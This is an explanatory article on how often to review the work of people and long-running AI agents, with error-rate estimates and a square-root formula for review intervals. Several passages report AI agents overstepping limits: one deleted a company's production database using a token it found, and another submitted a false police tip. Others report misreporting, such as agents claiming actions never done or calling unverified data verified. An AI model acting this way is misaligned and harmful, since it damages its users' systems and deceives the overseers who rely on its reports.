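# How often to review work: check-ins, feedback and performance reviews for people and long-running AI agents

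## What check-ins, feedback and performance reviews are for

Employers supervise work by checking on it, giving workers feedback, and reviewing each worker's record from time to time. Nearly all sizeable employers hold these reviews on a fixed schedule. *New approaches to dealing with performance management* (Murphy and DeNisi, 2023) cites a survey of 472 organizations in 22 countries, virtually all of which had a formal appraisal system. Many employers now also supervise AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf. *The New Science of Managing Agents* (Lattimer, Chong and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that 40% of large US companies are scaling up their use of agents this year.

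Anyone who supervises a person or an AI agent has to choose a review interval, the working time between one review and the next. With a shorter interval, the reviewer finds mistakes sooner, when they are easier to fix, but spends more time reviewing and interrupts the work more often.

### One mistake, found after an hour, a day and a week

Suppose an analyst and an AI agent are each asked on a Monday morning to forecast next month's sales for an online shop from its order database, then draw up the purchase orders. The database lists electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars, but neither of them notices. Within twenty minutes, both have read a $40 pair of headphones, listed as 4000, as a $4,000 pair. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI systems improve with experience, includes a database with the same quirk.

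A manager who checks after an hour will find that the analyst has loaded a table and perhaps made two charts. Correcting the mistake then takes five minutes. In the same hour, the agent may have cleaned the whole database, fitted a forecast and written half the report. Its mistake is still one line of code, but a dozen results depend on it. Rerunning them takes some computing and little else.

By the end of the day the analyst has a draft forecast in which electronics far outweighs everything else the shop sells. The analyst or a colleague may well have wondered why already. If not, most of a day's work needs redoing. The agent finished its forecast before noon and went on to the purchase orders, so the manager opens a polished report and has to trace an odd total back through hundreds of steps.

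After a week, the purchasing department has made plans based on the analyst's forecast, while the agent's orders have reached suppliers and some of the goods are on trucks. If the shop runs ten copies of the agent for ten regional catalogs, all ten may well have misread the prices in the same way. The agent can also work up to 168 hours in a week by running day and night, compared with about 40 for the analyst.

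The drawback of late reviews is the detection delay, the time between an error and its discovery. But a manager can see patterns in a week's work that don't show up in an hour's. One misread column is almost no evidence about the analyst, while three unchecked assumptions in five days suggest a habit, which calls for training or closer supervision rather than a corrected spreadsheet.

### Check-ins, feedback and performance reviews

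A check-in is a short, recurring look at work in progress, with a chance to correct it. Check-ins are hours, days or at most a few weeks apart, depending on the pace of the work. Feedback is information that a worker receives about how well the work went. It can come at any time, from a manager at a check-in, a customer or a failed software test. A performance review is a periodic judgment of a worker's record over months, often with consequences for pay or responsibility.

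Employers use the terms "check-in", "feedback" and "performance review" loosely. The North Carolina Office of State Human Resources schedules "quarterly check-ins" for state employees, with feedback throughout the year and a final rating at the end. US federal agencies call the meetings during the year progress reviews, and the Interior Business Center's *FY 2026 Performance Appraisal Progress Reviews* (2026) requires at least three in the year. Each is a formal discussion of an employee's progress against set standards. The year-end judgment is the rating of record, which covers an employee's performance over the entire appraisal period (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 5*, text as of January 2025). Amended rules took effect in August 2026 and changed how agencies distribute ratings. Supervisors must still assess performance, give feedback, document results and assign ratings,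 according to the memo announcing the change (Kupor, 2026, *Issuance of Regulations on Performance Appraisal*).

A quarterly meeting would come far too late for the headphones. Human resources sets the schedule for reviews that go on record, and managers decide separately when to check the work itself, often without a written rule. *Performance Appraisal and Management* (2024), from SIOP, the professional society for workplace psychologists, notes that appraisals typically bring formal feedback at least once a year and that research also supports more immediate feedback.

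There is a good reason to keep the two apart. Murphy and DeNisi distinguish performance appraisal, which assesses how well people work, from performance management, which covers whatever an organization does to improve it. Decisions about raises and promotions require a reliable overall ranking of employees, while decisions about training require a picture of one employee's strengths and weaknesses. They write that systems good at producing one kind of information are often poor at producing the other. Mixing the two can also damage check-ins, because an analyst who knows that a conversation will count toward a later rating has a motive to keep quiet about an odd total. But improvement efforts can be no better than the assessments behind them, so a manager who replaces ratings with friendly conversations still has to find out who is doing what badly.

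### Long-running agents and compounding errors

Lattimer and colleagues describe an agent as a language model plus a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and reference material. A long-running agent pursues a task through many steps, for hours or longer, with little human input. Its trace is the stored record of those steps, its tool calls (such as a database query or a command to run a program) and their results. Few people leave such a complete record of a day's work. A checkpoint is a planned point in a task at which a person inspects the work before it continues. In the shop, the obvious place for one is just before the purchase orders go to the suppliers. Software engineers also use "checkpoint" to mean a saved copy of a system's state, and it is sensible to save one at each inspection.

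Long tasks are fragile for an arithmetical reason. Suppose a task has ten steps, each step succeeds 90% of the time, the steps fail independently of one another, and nobody repairs an error. All ten then succeed together with probability

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about 35%. Five such steps come out clean 59% of the time. For a 90% chance of ten clean steps, each step would need to succeed about 99% of the time.

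Suppose a reviewer checks the work after the fifth step. If the reviewer finds and repairs every error made so far, only the last five steps can spoil the result, and the chance of a correct result rises from 35% to 59%. If the reviewer finds and repairs only seven errors in ten, the chance rises to about 51%, which is about two-thirds of the gain from a perfect review.

Real work doesn't fit these assumptions exactly. People and agents catch some of their own mistakes, which makes 35% too low, but an early mistake often causes later ones. Measured error rates also differ widely between tasks. The calculation gives only the chance that a run contains no error, and leaves out how much damage an error does. The shop's loss depended on how much work was built on a single error before anyone saw it.

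### Finding errors, teaching and keeping up effort

A supervisor who reviews someone's work can find errors, teach, and keep up effort. On the education website infed, *The functions of supervision* traces this division in social work to John Dawson, who listed administrative, educational and supportive functions in 1926, and to Alfred Kadushin, who later built a model of supervision on them. A table in *Evaluation of an inter-professional training program for student clinical supervision in Australia* lists Kadushin's scheme alongside Proctor's for clinical work, which has normative (keeping to standards), formative (teaching) and restorative (helping staff cope with work-related stress) functions. The supportive and restorative functions only partly match keeping up effort. Dawson's supportive function meant harmonious relations and team spirit, and Proctor's restorative one concerns strain.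 Both help people keep working well, but neither involves checking whether they are working hard.

Finding errors is at least as important a reason to review agents as it is to review people, and a casual look may miss them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied cases in which an agent departs from what its user expected, such as by exceeding the request, acting without approval or reporting an action that never took place. They identified 23 categories of these failures in a collection of 163,487 Reddit posts, then presented concrete scenarios to 73 experienced users. The failures users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. Users who had never experienced a given failure, but thought it plausible, rated it as less noticeable than users who had experienced it. The study measured these perceptions, not how often users would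 actually have caught the failures. Still, the ratings suggest that it is risky to judge an agent by whether its final report looks right.

Teaching is where people and agents differ most in practice. An analyst who hears about the cents will probably remember it next month. Even with people the benefit is uncertain: in a 1996 review of the research that Murphy and DeNisi summarize, feedback lowered performance in about a third of cases. An agent may start its next task with no trace of the correction unless someone has stored it. *Continual Learning Bench* measures how much a stored history helps. Asawa and colleagues gave AI systems sequences of related problems and ran each system twice, once with its history of earlier problems and once starting fresh on every problem. They then calculated

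(score with history − score without) ÷ (best possible score − score without),

which is the share of the available improvement that the system captured. The best system managed 25.4%. It simply kept the whole conversation in view, and several purpose-built memory systems did worse; one of them, the most expensive to run, captured 8.6%. A common failure was to settle on a wrong belief early and hold on to it despite feedback that the answers were wrong. That would be the shop's problem exactly. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

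Better record-keeping also helps. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026), an agent that repaired code kept short written instructions from earlier tasks. Its average performance rose from 0.713 to 0.816 when it used only instructions that came from the same family of tasks and had passed a test before being stored. In a larger set of 27 comparisons, the gain was 0.063 over an agent with one shared memory for all tasks, and 0.055 over an agent that never updated its memory. The shared memory was therefore slightly worse than no updates, because a lesson from one kind of task can do harm in another. A reviewer who wants a correction to last has to write it down, test it, and store it so that the agent uses it only for relevant tasks.

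Keeping up effort is mostly a concern with people, who tire, lose interest, and respond to recognition and pay. The annual review is a weak way to motivate them, though. Murphy and DeNisi put typical merit raises at 2–3%, while raises much below 7% have little motivating effect. An agent has no salary or career, but it can run for hours without getting anywhere, which wastes money much as idleness does. Mittal and colleagues found this to be one of the failures users encounter most often. The remedy is a limit on time or spending, plus a check-in on what has changed since the last one.

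### How far management research applies to agents

Lattimer and colleagues propose a field called Agent Management Science, the study of how to organize and oversee agents. They build on decades of research on human organizations but do not expect every finding to transfer. Their main demonstration used the model GPT-6.1 Sol on 23 of the hardest problems in a set of research-level mathematics questions. Agents working independently solved 35% of them, and a team of four solved 57%. An organization that worked in phases, exploring alternatives and having a team check each promising answer, solved 78%. In another experiment, the same ten agents worked either as one group or as separate teams. Which arrangement did better depended on the task, as contingency theory in management research would predict, and the difference was up to 13 percentage points. These results are good evidence that management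 ideas are worth trying on agents, but they don't support any particular review interval because neither experiment varied it.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches managers, had expected people to design the organization of agents for some time yet, but in *The Dot and the Swarm* (2026) he concludes that AI can learn to organize work too. If so, advice on how to arrange a team of agents may soon be out of date. The need for review is less affected, because a self-organized team can still misread a price column and leave the shop to pay for the headphones. *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (2026) advises managers to ask which human remains accountable, and that person needs some way of knowing what the agents did.

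As a rough guide, findings about the work itself should also apply to agents, such as that errors accumulate, late discovery costs more, and some tasks need closer watching than others. Findings about human reviewers, such as how their attention fades, apply unchanged wherever a person reads an agent's trace. Findings about workers' feelings are less likely to apply. Resentment of criticism, a sense of fairness and the wish for promotion explain much of how people respond to reviews, and Lattimer and colleagues point out that agents do not have human incentives and motivations. Agents also tend to agree with what they are told at a check-in even when it is wrong, so they may accept a reviewer's mistaken correction without objecting.

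Unlike a manager with an employee, an operator can roll an agent back to its state before a mistake. The operator can then replay the run from there, or fork it by making copies that each try a different approach. In the shop, the manager could restore the agent to its state at 9:20 on Monday, add a sentence about cents, and have a corrected forecast by lunchtime. A mistake discovered late is then much easier to fix than it would be with the analyst, provided that everything the agent changed can be restored too.

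That is a large proviso, because some actions are hard to undo. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, describes an incident in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. A coding agent on a routine task ran into a credential mismatch, found an access token in an unrelated file, and deleted a storage volume that held the company's production database and its backups. Thirty hours later, the founder was still working to restore service. Sent emails, payments and shipped goods are just as hard to take back.

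The last difference is that models' mistakes are less independent than people's. Two analysts usually make different mistakes, which is why a second reviewer helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one set, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) the figure was 87%, and a majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905. Exam questions are very different from week-long tasks, but if different models overlap this much, a copy of the same model is a poor independent check. When Kim and colleagues used models as graders,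 a grader passed wrong answers that matched its own. However, a reviewer who finds an error in one copy knows where to look in all the others.

### What a review schedule depends on

Four quantities settle how long the interval should be, and they can be combined into a formula.

- The error rate is how many consequential errors arise per hour or per step of work. The more there are, the sooner someone should look. For agents, steps are often the better unit, since an hour can hold a handful of them or several hundred.
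- The damage per hour of delay is what an undiscovered error costs for each further hour it stays in place. For the analyst this is mainly wasted work. For the agent it stays small as long as everything is reversible, then jumps when the purchase orders go out, so an even spacing of reviews may suit the analyst and not the agent.
- The cost of a review includes the reviewer's time and any time that the worker stands idle. It can swallow the whole benefit of delegating. One Reddit user, whom Mittal and colleagues paraphrase, watched an agent so closely that the job took several times longer than doing it by hand.
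- The detection probability is the chance that a review finds an error that is there. A daily review that finds half of the errors present leaves a quarter of them in place after two days, if the second look is independent of the first. When the same reviewer reads the same summary in the same way, it seldom is.

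## Estimating how fast work goes wrong between reviews

To set a review schedule, a supervisor first estimates how often errors arise, how fast they spread into other work and how long they stay hidden. Research provides rough starting values for people and for agents. The supervisor should replace these with figures from their own records once they have enough of them.

### How quickly people lose a skill

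People get worse at things they don't practice. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on trained skills that people then left unused. There was almost no loss right after training, but after more than a year the loss was 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92% of people did at the end of training. Skill declined more on cognitive tasks and tasks that demand accuracy than on physical tasks and tasks that demand speed.

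These figures apply to skills that go completely unused. An analyst who queries databases every day isn't forgetting how, but may be badly out of practice at closing the annual accounts. How much a rarely used skill has faded depends on the time since the person last used it, which may be much longer than the time since the last review.

The loss can also come early. *Evaluation of Staff's Retention of ACLS and BLS Skills* (Smith, Gilcreast and Pierce, 2008) retested nurses after resuscitation courses. At three months, 63% passed the basic test and 30% passed the advanced one. At twelve months, 58% and 14% passed, respectively. The loss of advanced skill slowed after the first three months. At the initial rate, fewer than 1% would have passed after a year (0.3⁴ ≈ 0.008). A yearly retest would have found the problem about nine months after most of the loss.

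Daily practice prevents forgetting, but it doesn't reliably make people better. *Systematic Review: The Relationship between Clinical Experience and Quality of Health Care* (Choudhry, Fletcher and Soumerai, 2005) covers 62 studies of doctors. Doctors with more years in practice did worse on every measure in about half of the studies, and better on every measure in only one. Many studies compared older doctors with younger ones, so part of the gap may reflect what medical schools taught decades ago.

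In *Do Psychotherapists Improve with Time and Experience?*, Goldberg and colleagues (2016) followed 170 therapists for an average of almost five years. Their patients' results got very slightly worse over time, although some therapists improved and fewer patients dropped out early. Detecting such a slow decline takes years of records, so a weekly check-in would not reveal it.

### Telling lost skill from lost effort

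Effort can fall within a single shift, even on a task people know well. Dai, Milkman and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Time at Work and Time Off From Work on Rule Compliance*, studied hand washing by more than 4,000 caregivers in 35 hospitals. Compliance fell by an average of 8.7 percentage points from the start to the end of a typical 12-hour shift, and was higher after longer breaks between shifts.

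A supervisor can often tell lost skill from lost effort by asking the person to do the task again, rested and knowing that someone will check it. If the work is then good, the cause is more likely fatigue, boredom or workload. If the same mistakes come back, the person needs training. The cause also affects the estimate, because errors from lost skill depend on the time since the last practice, while errors from lost effort depend on the hours already worked.

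Neither kind of decline applies directly to agents. A model's weights stay the same however long it sits unused, so its error rate depends mainly on the task and on what has already happened in the run. That rate can still change suddenly if the provider replaces the model or someone edits its instructions.

### Turning an agent's time horizon into an error rate

For agents, the most widely used public measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task that an agent is predicted to have a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a human expert would need. A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can run unattended for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

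Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to extend this figure to other lengths of task. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human task time, however far it has got. Its chance of success then halves with every additional horizon's worth of work, as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life. If h is the 50% horizon and t the length of the task,

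chance of success = 2^(−t/h), and error rate = ln 2 ÷ h ≈ 0.693 ÷ h.

The reasoning is the same as for the ten-step task, but with minutes instead of steps. An "error" here is a mistake that makes the agent fail the task, so the rate excludes mistakes that the agent fixes and flaws that a test doesn't penalize.

An agent with a horizon of 40 hours, about a working week, has an error rate of 0.693 ÷ 40 ≈ 0.017 per hour of human task time, or about one fatal error every 58 hours. Its chance of success on a task that would take a person eight hours is 2^(−8/40), or 87%. If it works five times as fast as a person, it does those 58 hours of work in less than 12 hours of clock time. A supervisor who schedules reviews by the clock has to make this last conversion, and should measure the agent's speed from its own runs.

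The best models now have a time horizon of roughly forty hours. METR updated its measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon of the leading models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace, an error rate estimated for the best model in the summer would be about double the rate for its successor in the fall.

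The horizons are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval converts to a range from one fatal error per 8 hours of human task time to one per 95 hours. The human times are also estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error in those times as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

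A bigger problem is that METR's tasks are more self-contained than most work and have clearer criteria for success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons, extrapolated from a broader capability index, with data from AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison relies on extrapolation, and Naam is arguing against forecasts of rapid progress. But even if the true gap is a third as large, a published horizon is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail in a particular office.

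### Whether errors become more frequent during a task

The formula also assumes a constant failure rate, which early results put in doubt. At a constant rate, the task length for 80% success should be about a third of the length for 50% success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found a ratio of only a sixth to a quarter.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the constant rate after a new analysis of METR's data. The analysis used a Weibull curve, which adds a number k to the formula:

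chance of success = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

When k is 1, the error rate is constant. When k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on, and when k is above 1 it rises. The agents clustered around 0.6, and humans came out at about 0.37. For an agent with a 40-hour horizon, the two curves give these chances of success:

| Length of task in human time | Constant rate (k = 1) | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
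| 1 hour | 98% | 93% |
| 8 hours | 87% | 77% |
| 40 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 80 hours | 25% | 35% |

The two curves differ most at high reliability, which is what a careful supervisor would want. With a constant failure rate, the agent is 99% reliable on tasks of up to about 35 minutes. With k at 0.6, that limit falls to about two minutes. Ord concludes that horizons for 99% reliability are very uncertain, and METR doesn't report them.

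But a curve can fall even if no single task gets safer as it goes on. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and 16 hours on the rest, and the error rate within each task is constant. The agent completes 73% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same error rate, it would complete 28% of four-hour tasks, but it completes 45%, because nearly all of its successes on four-hour tasks come from the easier kind. The nurses' results could have a similar explanation, if some of them forgot quickly and others hardly at all.

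Real tasks differ in this way. METR found that a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that were 90 minutes to three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a horizon curve of the usual shape can never rule out an error rate that rises within tasks. Running each task more than once can help. If every task of a given length independently has a 50% chance of success on each run, two runs of the same task both succeed 25% of the time. If half the tasks always succeed and the others always fail, both runs succeed 50% of the time. The observed percentage shows how much of the variation comes from differences between tasks, and so how much could come from a changing error rate within them.

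Zhao applied this method to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence that the error rate falls within tasks. For the five leading models in METR's older data set, the results suggested a rising rate. In the newer data set, the apparent rise depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and it disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. All these results depend on assumptions that can't be tested with these data. The apparent rise could also mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

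*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that difficulty for AI barely changes between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. So for tasks shorter than half an hour, an error rate per task may be more useful than an error rate per minute.

Experiments that lengthen the same kind of task give more direct evidence of how fast work goes wrong. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) covers 10,664 runs. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the best fit was a geometric decline in success, which is what a constant error rate per step would produce. In the other eight, success dropped sharply at a certain length, and strong models stayed almost perfect until then. A spotless record on shorter tasks can't be used to predict such a drop, so an estimate shouldn't be extended far beyond the lengths already tried.

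Errors can also lead to more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. Most models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best in one test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100. This was also true of larger models.

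Models that reason at length before answering did not show this effect. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were just as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Since most leading agents now reason this way, the effect is probably weaker in them than in the models that first showed it. But however carefully an agent reasons, a mistake can still spread through the files it works from, as the misread prices did in the shop.

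A constant error rate is therefore a reasonable first guess for an agent, provided the supervisor checks whether errors cluster late in runs or after an earlier mistake.

### How long errors stay hidden

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced errors in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. For each run, they looked for the earliest error that led to the failure and the point where it became visible as a wrong final output or a dead end. In the 88 runs where they could compare the two, the error began at a median of 18% of the way through, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. In a ten-hour run, those proportions would mean an error 1.8 hours in, followed by 6.7 hours of work before it became visible.

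The errors also spread. A typical error passed through five recorded stages between its origin and the symptom, often going from one agent's belief to a message and then to another agent's action. Made-up facts tended to surface sooner, after a median of five steps, compared with 8.5 for misread information such as the headphones mistake.

Much of this delay was avoidable. In 72% of the runs, the trace contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The agents usually didn't mention the evidence, but sometimes they acknowledged it and carried on. For example, a verifying agent noted that distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. In 31% of all the runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem. None of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action but kept the underlying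 false belief.

The study has serious limits, so 0.18 and 0.67 aren't reliable enough to use as constants in a review schedule. It includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often errors arise, and it leaves out every error that an agent caught in time to succeed. Most of the runs came from older systems, and many were only about ten steps long. Claude did the annotation without a check of its agreement with human annotators, though in 59% of the 88 runs its starting point fell within one step of the decisive mistake that human labelers had marked. The general pattern is still plausible, and Wang and colleagues cite a separate study of 1,794 coding-agent runs in which first errors typically came early and symptoms much later.

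All these runs ended in a visible failure, but some errors never produce one. In July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic (2026) described a series of such actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published in October. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune (2026) in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*. An agent can submit a form in seconds, and a false tip may not make anything else in the run go wrong, so how long the error goes unnoticed depends on when someone reads the trace or whether the recipient complains.

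### Estimating an error rate from one's own logs

A supervisor with a few weeks of records can make a better estimate than any of these published figures. The same procedure works for people and agents.

1. Decide what counts as a consequential error, such as one that would have changed an order, a payment or a decision. Then choose a unit of work. Hours suit most people, and steps or human task time suit agents.
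2. Pick finished work at random, including work that looked fine, and check it against the original sources. A sample of complaints and failures has the same flaw as the 95 runs, since it gives no idea of how much work went well.
3. For each error, write down when it arose, when someone found it and how much later work relied on it. In an agent's trace the starting point is usually a particular step. With people it may take a conversation.
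4. Divide the number of errors by the amount of work checked. Six errors in 400 hours make 0.015 per hour, or one in 67 hours. With so few errors the estimate is loose: the 95% interval runs from about one in 180 hours to one in 31. If checkers find only some of the errors present, divide the rate by the share they find. At 60%, 0.015 becomes 0.025.
5. Work out separate rates for different kinds of task and for early and late parts of the work. For agents, compare steps before the first error with steps after it, and run a few tasks several times to see whether failures belong to particular tasks. For people, compare the start of a shift with the end, and familiar tasks with rare ones.
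6. Take the median detection delay, but treat it as a minimum. Errors that nobody has found yet aren't in it, and they include the ones that stay hidden longest. Rechecking a few pieces of work from several months ago will turn up some of them.

If ten copies of an agent misread the same price column, that counts as one mistake when estimating how often new mistakes arise, but as ten when estimating the damage. For the same reason, 200 hours without a mistake from ten copies doing the same job are much weaker evidence of a low error rate than 200 such hours on varied work.

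Often the log contains no errors, but the true error rate may still be above zero. If errors arise independently at a constant rate r, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when rn is about 3, so the rate is below 3 ÷ n with 95% confidence. After 200 hours with no errors found, the true rate could be as high as 0.015 per hour, the same as the estimate from six errors in 400 hours. If checkers find only 60% of errors, the limit rises to 0.025 per hour.

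The upper limit is the safer figure when an error would do serious damage or be hard to undo. For routine work it is too pessimistic, and a common compromise is to count half an error, which gives 0.5 ÷ 200 = 0.0025 errors per hour. Either figure can be used to calculate a review interval, and it should be updated as the record grows. The count should start again when the model, the tools or the kind of task changes, because the error-free hours were recorded under the old conditions.

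## Calculating the interval between reviews

To calculate a review interval, a supervisor needs the approximate error rate, the cost of a review, and the damage an undiscovered error does per hour. The best interval minimizes the sum of review costs and damage from errors.

### The basic rule

Let c be the cost of one review, λ (lambda) the error rate per hour, d the damage one error does per hour until someone finds it, and T the review interval in hours. Suppose for now that every review finds all the errors present and that the worker corrects them at once.

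With a review every T hours, reviewing costs c/T per hour. An error is equally likely to arise at any moment between two reviews, so it stays hidden for half the interval on average and does dT/2 of damage. New errors arise at a rate of λ per hour, so

cost per hour = c/T + λdT/2.

As T grows, the first term falls and the second rises. The total is lowest where its derivative, −c/T² + λd/2, is zero, which happens at

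T = √(2c/(λd)).

Suppose a review takes 20 minutes and the reviewer's time costs $90 an hour, so c is $30. The worker makes one consequential error every 20 hours on average (λ = 0.05), and each error spoils $40 worth of work per hour. The best interval is then √(60/2) = √30, or about 5.5 hours, and the total cost is about $11 per hour of work.

| Review interval | Reviewing, per hour | Damage, per hour | Total, per hour |
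|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $30.00 | $1.00 | $31.00 |
| 2.75 hours | $10.91 | $2.75 | $13.66 |
| 5.5 hours | $5.45 | $5.50 | $10.95 |
| 11 hours | $2.73 | $11.00 | $13.73 |
| 40 hours | $0.75 | $40.00 | $40.75 |

At the best interval, reviews cost as much as the damage from errors discovered late. A supervisor can therefore judge an existing schedule without a formula, by comparing the two costs over a year. If the errors cost far more than the reviews, the reviews were too far apart.

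Because of the square root, the interval changes slowly. If errors become four times as frequent, the interval should halve.

### Sources of the rule in engineering

Barlow and Proschan worked out the theory in the 1960s for equipment whose failures come to light only when someone checks. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of the textbook *Maintenance Theory of Reliability*, restates their model, with standby generators in hospitals and missiles in storage among its examples. Each check has a fixed cost, and a failed unit causes a fixed loss per hour until the next check. If failures arise at a constant rate, the exact best interval solves

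e^(λT) − (1 + λT) = λc/d,

and the square-root rule is a close approximation when λT is small. In the $30 example the exact answer is 5.2 hours. The textbook model follows a unit only until someone finds its first failure, which accounts for the small difference. The chapter also points out that the rule has the same form as a classic one for inventory, in which a shop weighs the cost of placing an order against the cost of storing goods.

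Computer engineers arrived at the same formula from a different problem. A crash destroys all the work a program has done since its state was last saved, but saving takes time too. In 1974 Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, showed that the time lost is lowest when the interval between saves is about

√(2 × time to save × average time between failures).

A crash again loses half an interval of work on average, everything since the last save. In Young's example, a computer failed every 14.7 hours on average and took 15 seconds to save its work, so the best interval between saves was 21 minutes.

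Unlike a crash, an agent's mistake may go unnoticed through several saves, so the newest copies contain it too. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) concludes that when errors take very long to detect, saves should be at least as far apart as the detection delay. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) finds that Young's rule still works as a first approximation if the delay is short compared with the time between errors. An operator who expects to roll an agent back should therefore keep the copy from the last review the work passed, plus an older one in case that review missed a mistake.

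### Why a rough estimate is enough

If the chosen interval is r times the best one, the total cost is (r + 1/r)/2 times the minimum. Reviewing twice or half as often as is best raises the total by only 25%. If the estimated error rate is wrong by a factor of two, the interval is off by a factor of √2, which adds only 6%.

This makes even a short log useful. For the log with six errors in 400 hours, the same costs of $30 and $40 give an interval of 10 hours. That interval costs 13% more than the best interval if the true error rate is at the low end of its 95% range, and 7% more if it is at the high end.

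El-Sayed and Schroeder, in *Checkpoint/Restart in Practice*, tested Young's rule on nearly ten years of failure logs from 20 computer systems at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The failures broke several of the rule's assumptions. On some systems they came in clusters, and failure rates changed as the machines aged. Even so, the share of time wasted was in most cases within 2% of the share under the best fixed interval. Misjudging the time between failures by a factor of two raised waste by 5–10%. When the researchers updated the estimated failure rate over time, averages over the last 30 days or more worked well on every system. A supervisor who sees one error a month would need a longer window, since these logs held 23,600 failures.

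The rule has also worked for an AI agent under laboratory conditions. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra carried out chains of 16 arithmetic steps, with an error rate of about 5% per step. After every k steps a program checked the result, and if it was wrong, the agent redid all k steps. The program never missed an error, which no human reviewer can match. Because an error wastes a full interval of work instead of half, the 2 disappears from the formula and the best k is roughly √(c/ε), where c is the number of model calls a check counts as and ε is the error rate per step. The researchers counted each check as 1, 4 and 16 calls in turn. Of the intervals they tested, those that used the fewest calls overall were 4, 8 and 16 steps, as they had predicted, so each fourfold rise in c doubled the best interval.

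Even when the estimate is rough, it helps to use different intervals for different kinds of task. In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) had one AI model inspect another's work on 300 software repairs and give it advice every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. On the 145 repairs that the agent could manage alone, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval. On the other 155, it succeeded 24% of the time with advice every 3 steps and 14% with advice every 15. In both groups, advice every 3 steps used over 40% more computing than advice every 15. Nobody knows beforehand which group a new task belongs to, but a log that separates kinds of task gives a fair idea.

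The error rate can also change over time, for instance when an employee returns from a long absence. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* lets the frequency of checks vary continuously. When damage is proportional to the delay, the same square-root rule applies, with the current error rate replacing the constant one. Even spacing may not be best within a single task either. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) derives schedules in which the gaps never shrink as the task goes on.

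### Which costs to include

The variable c should include only the fixed cost of a review, which is the part that doesn't depend on how much work there is to look at. Opening the files, recalling what the task was and interrupting the worker take about as long after two hours of work as after ten. Reading time grows with the amount of work, so the total over a month hardly depends on the schedule. If only 8 of the 20 minutes are fixed, c is $12 and the best interval is 3.5 hours. If the whole cost is reading time, Zhao and colleagues find that it's best to check after every step.

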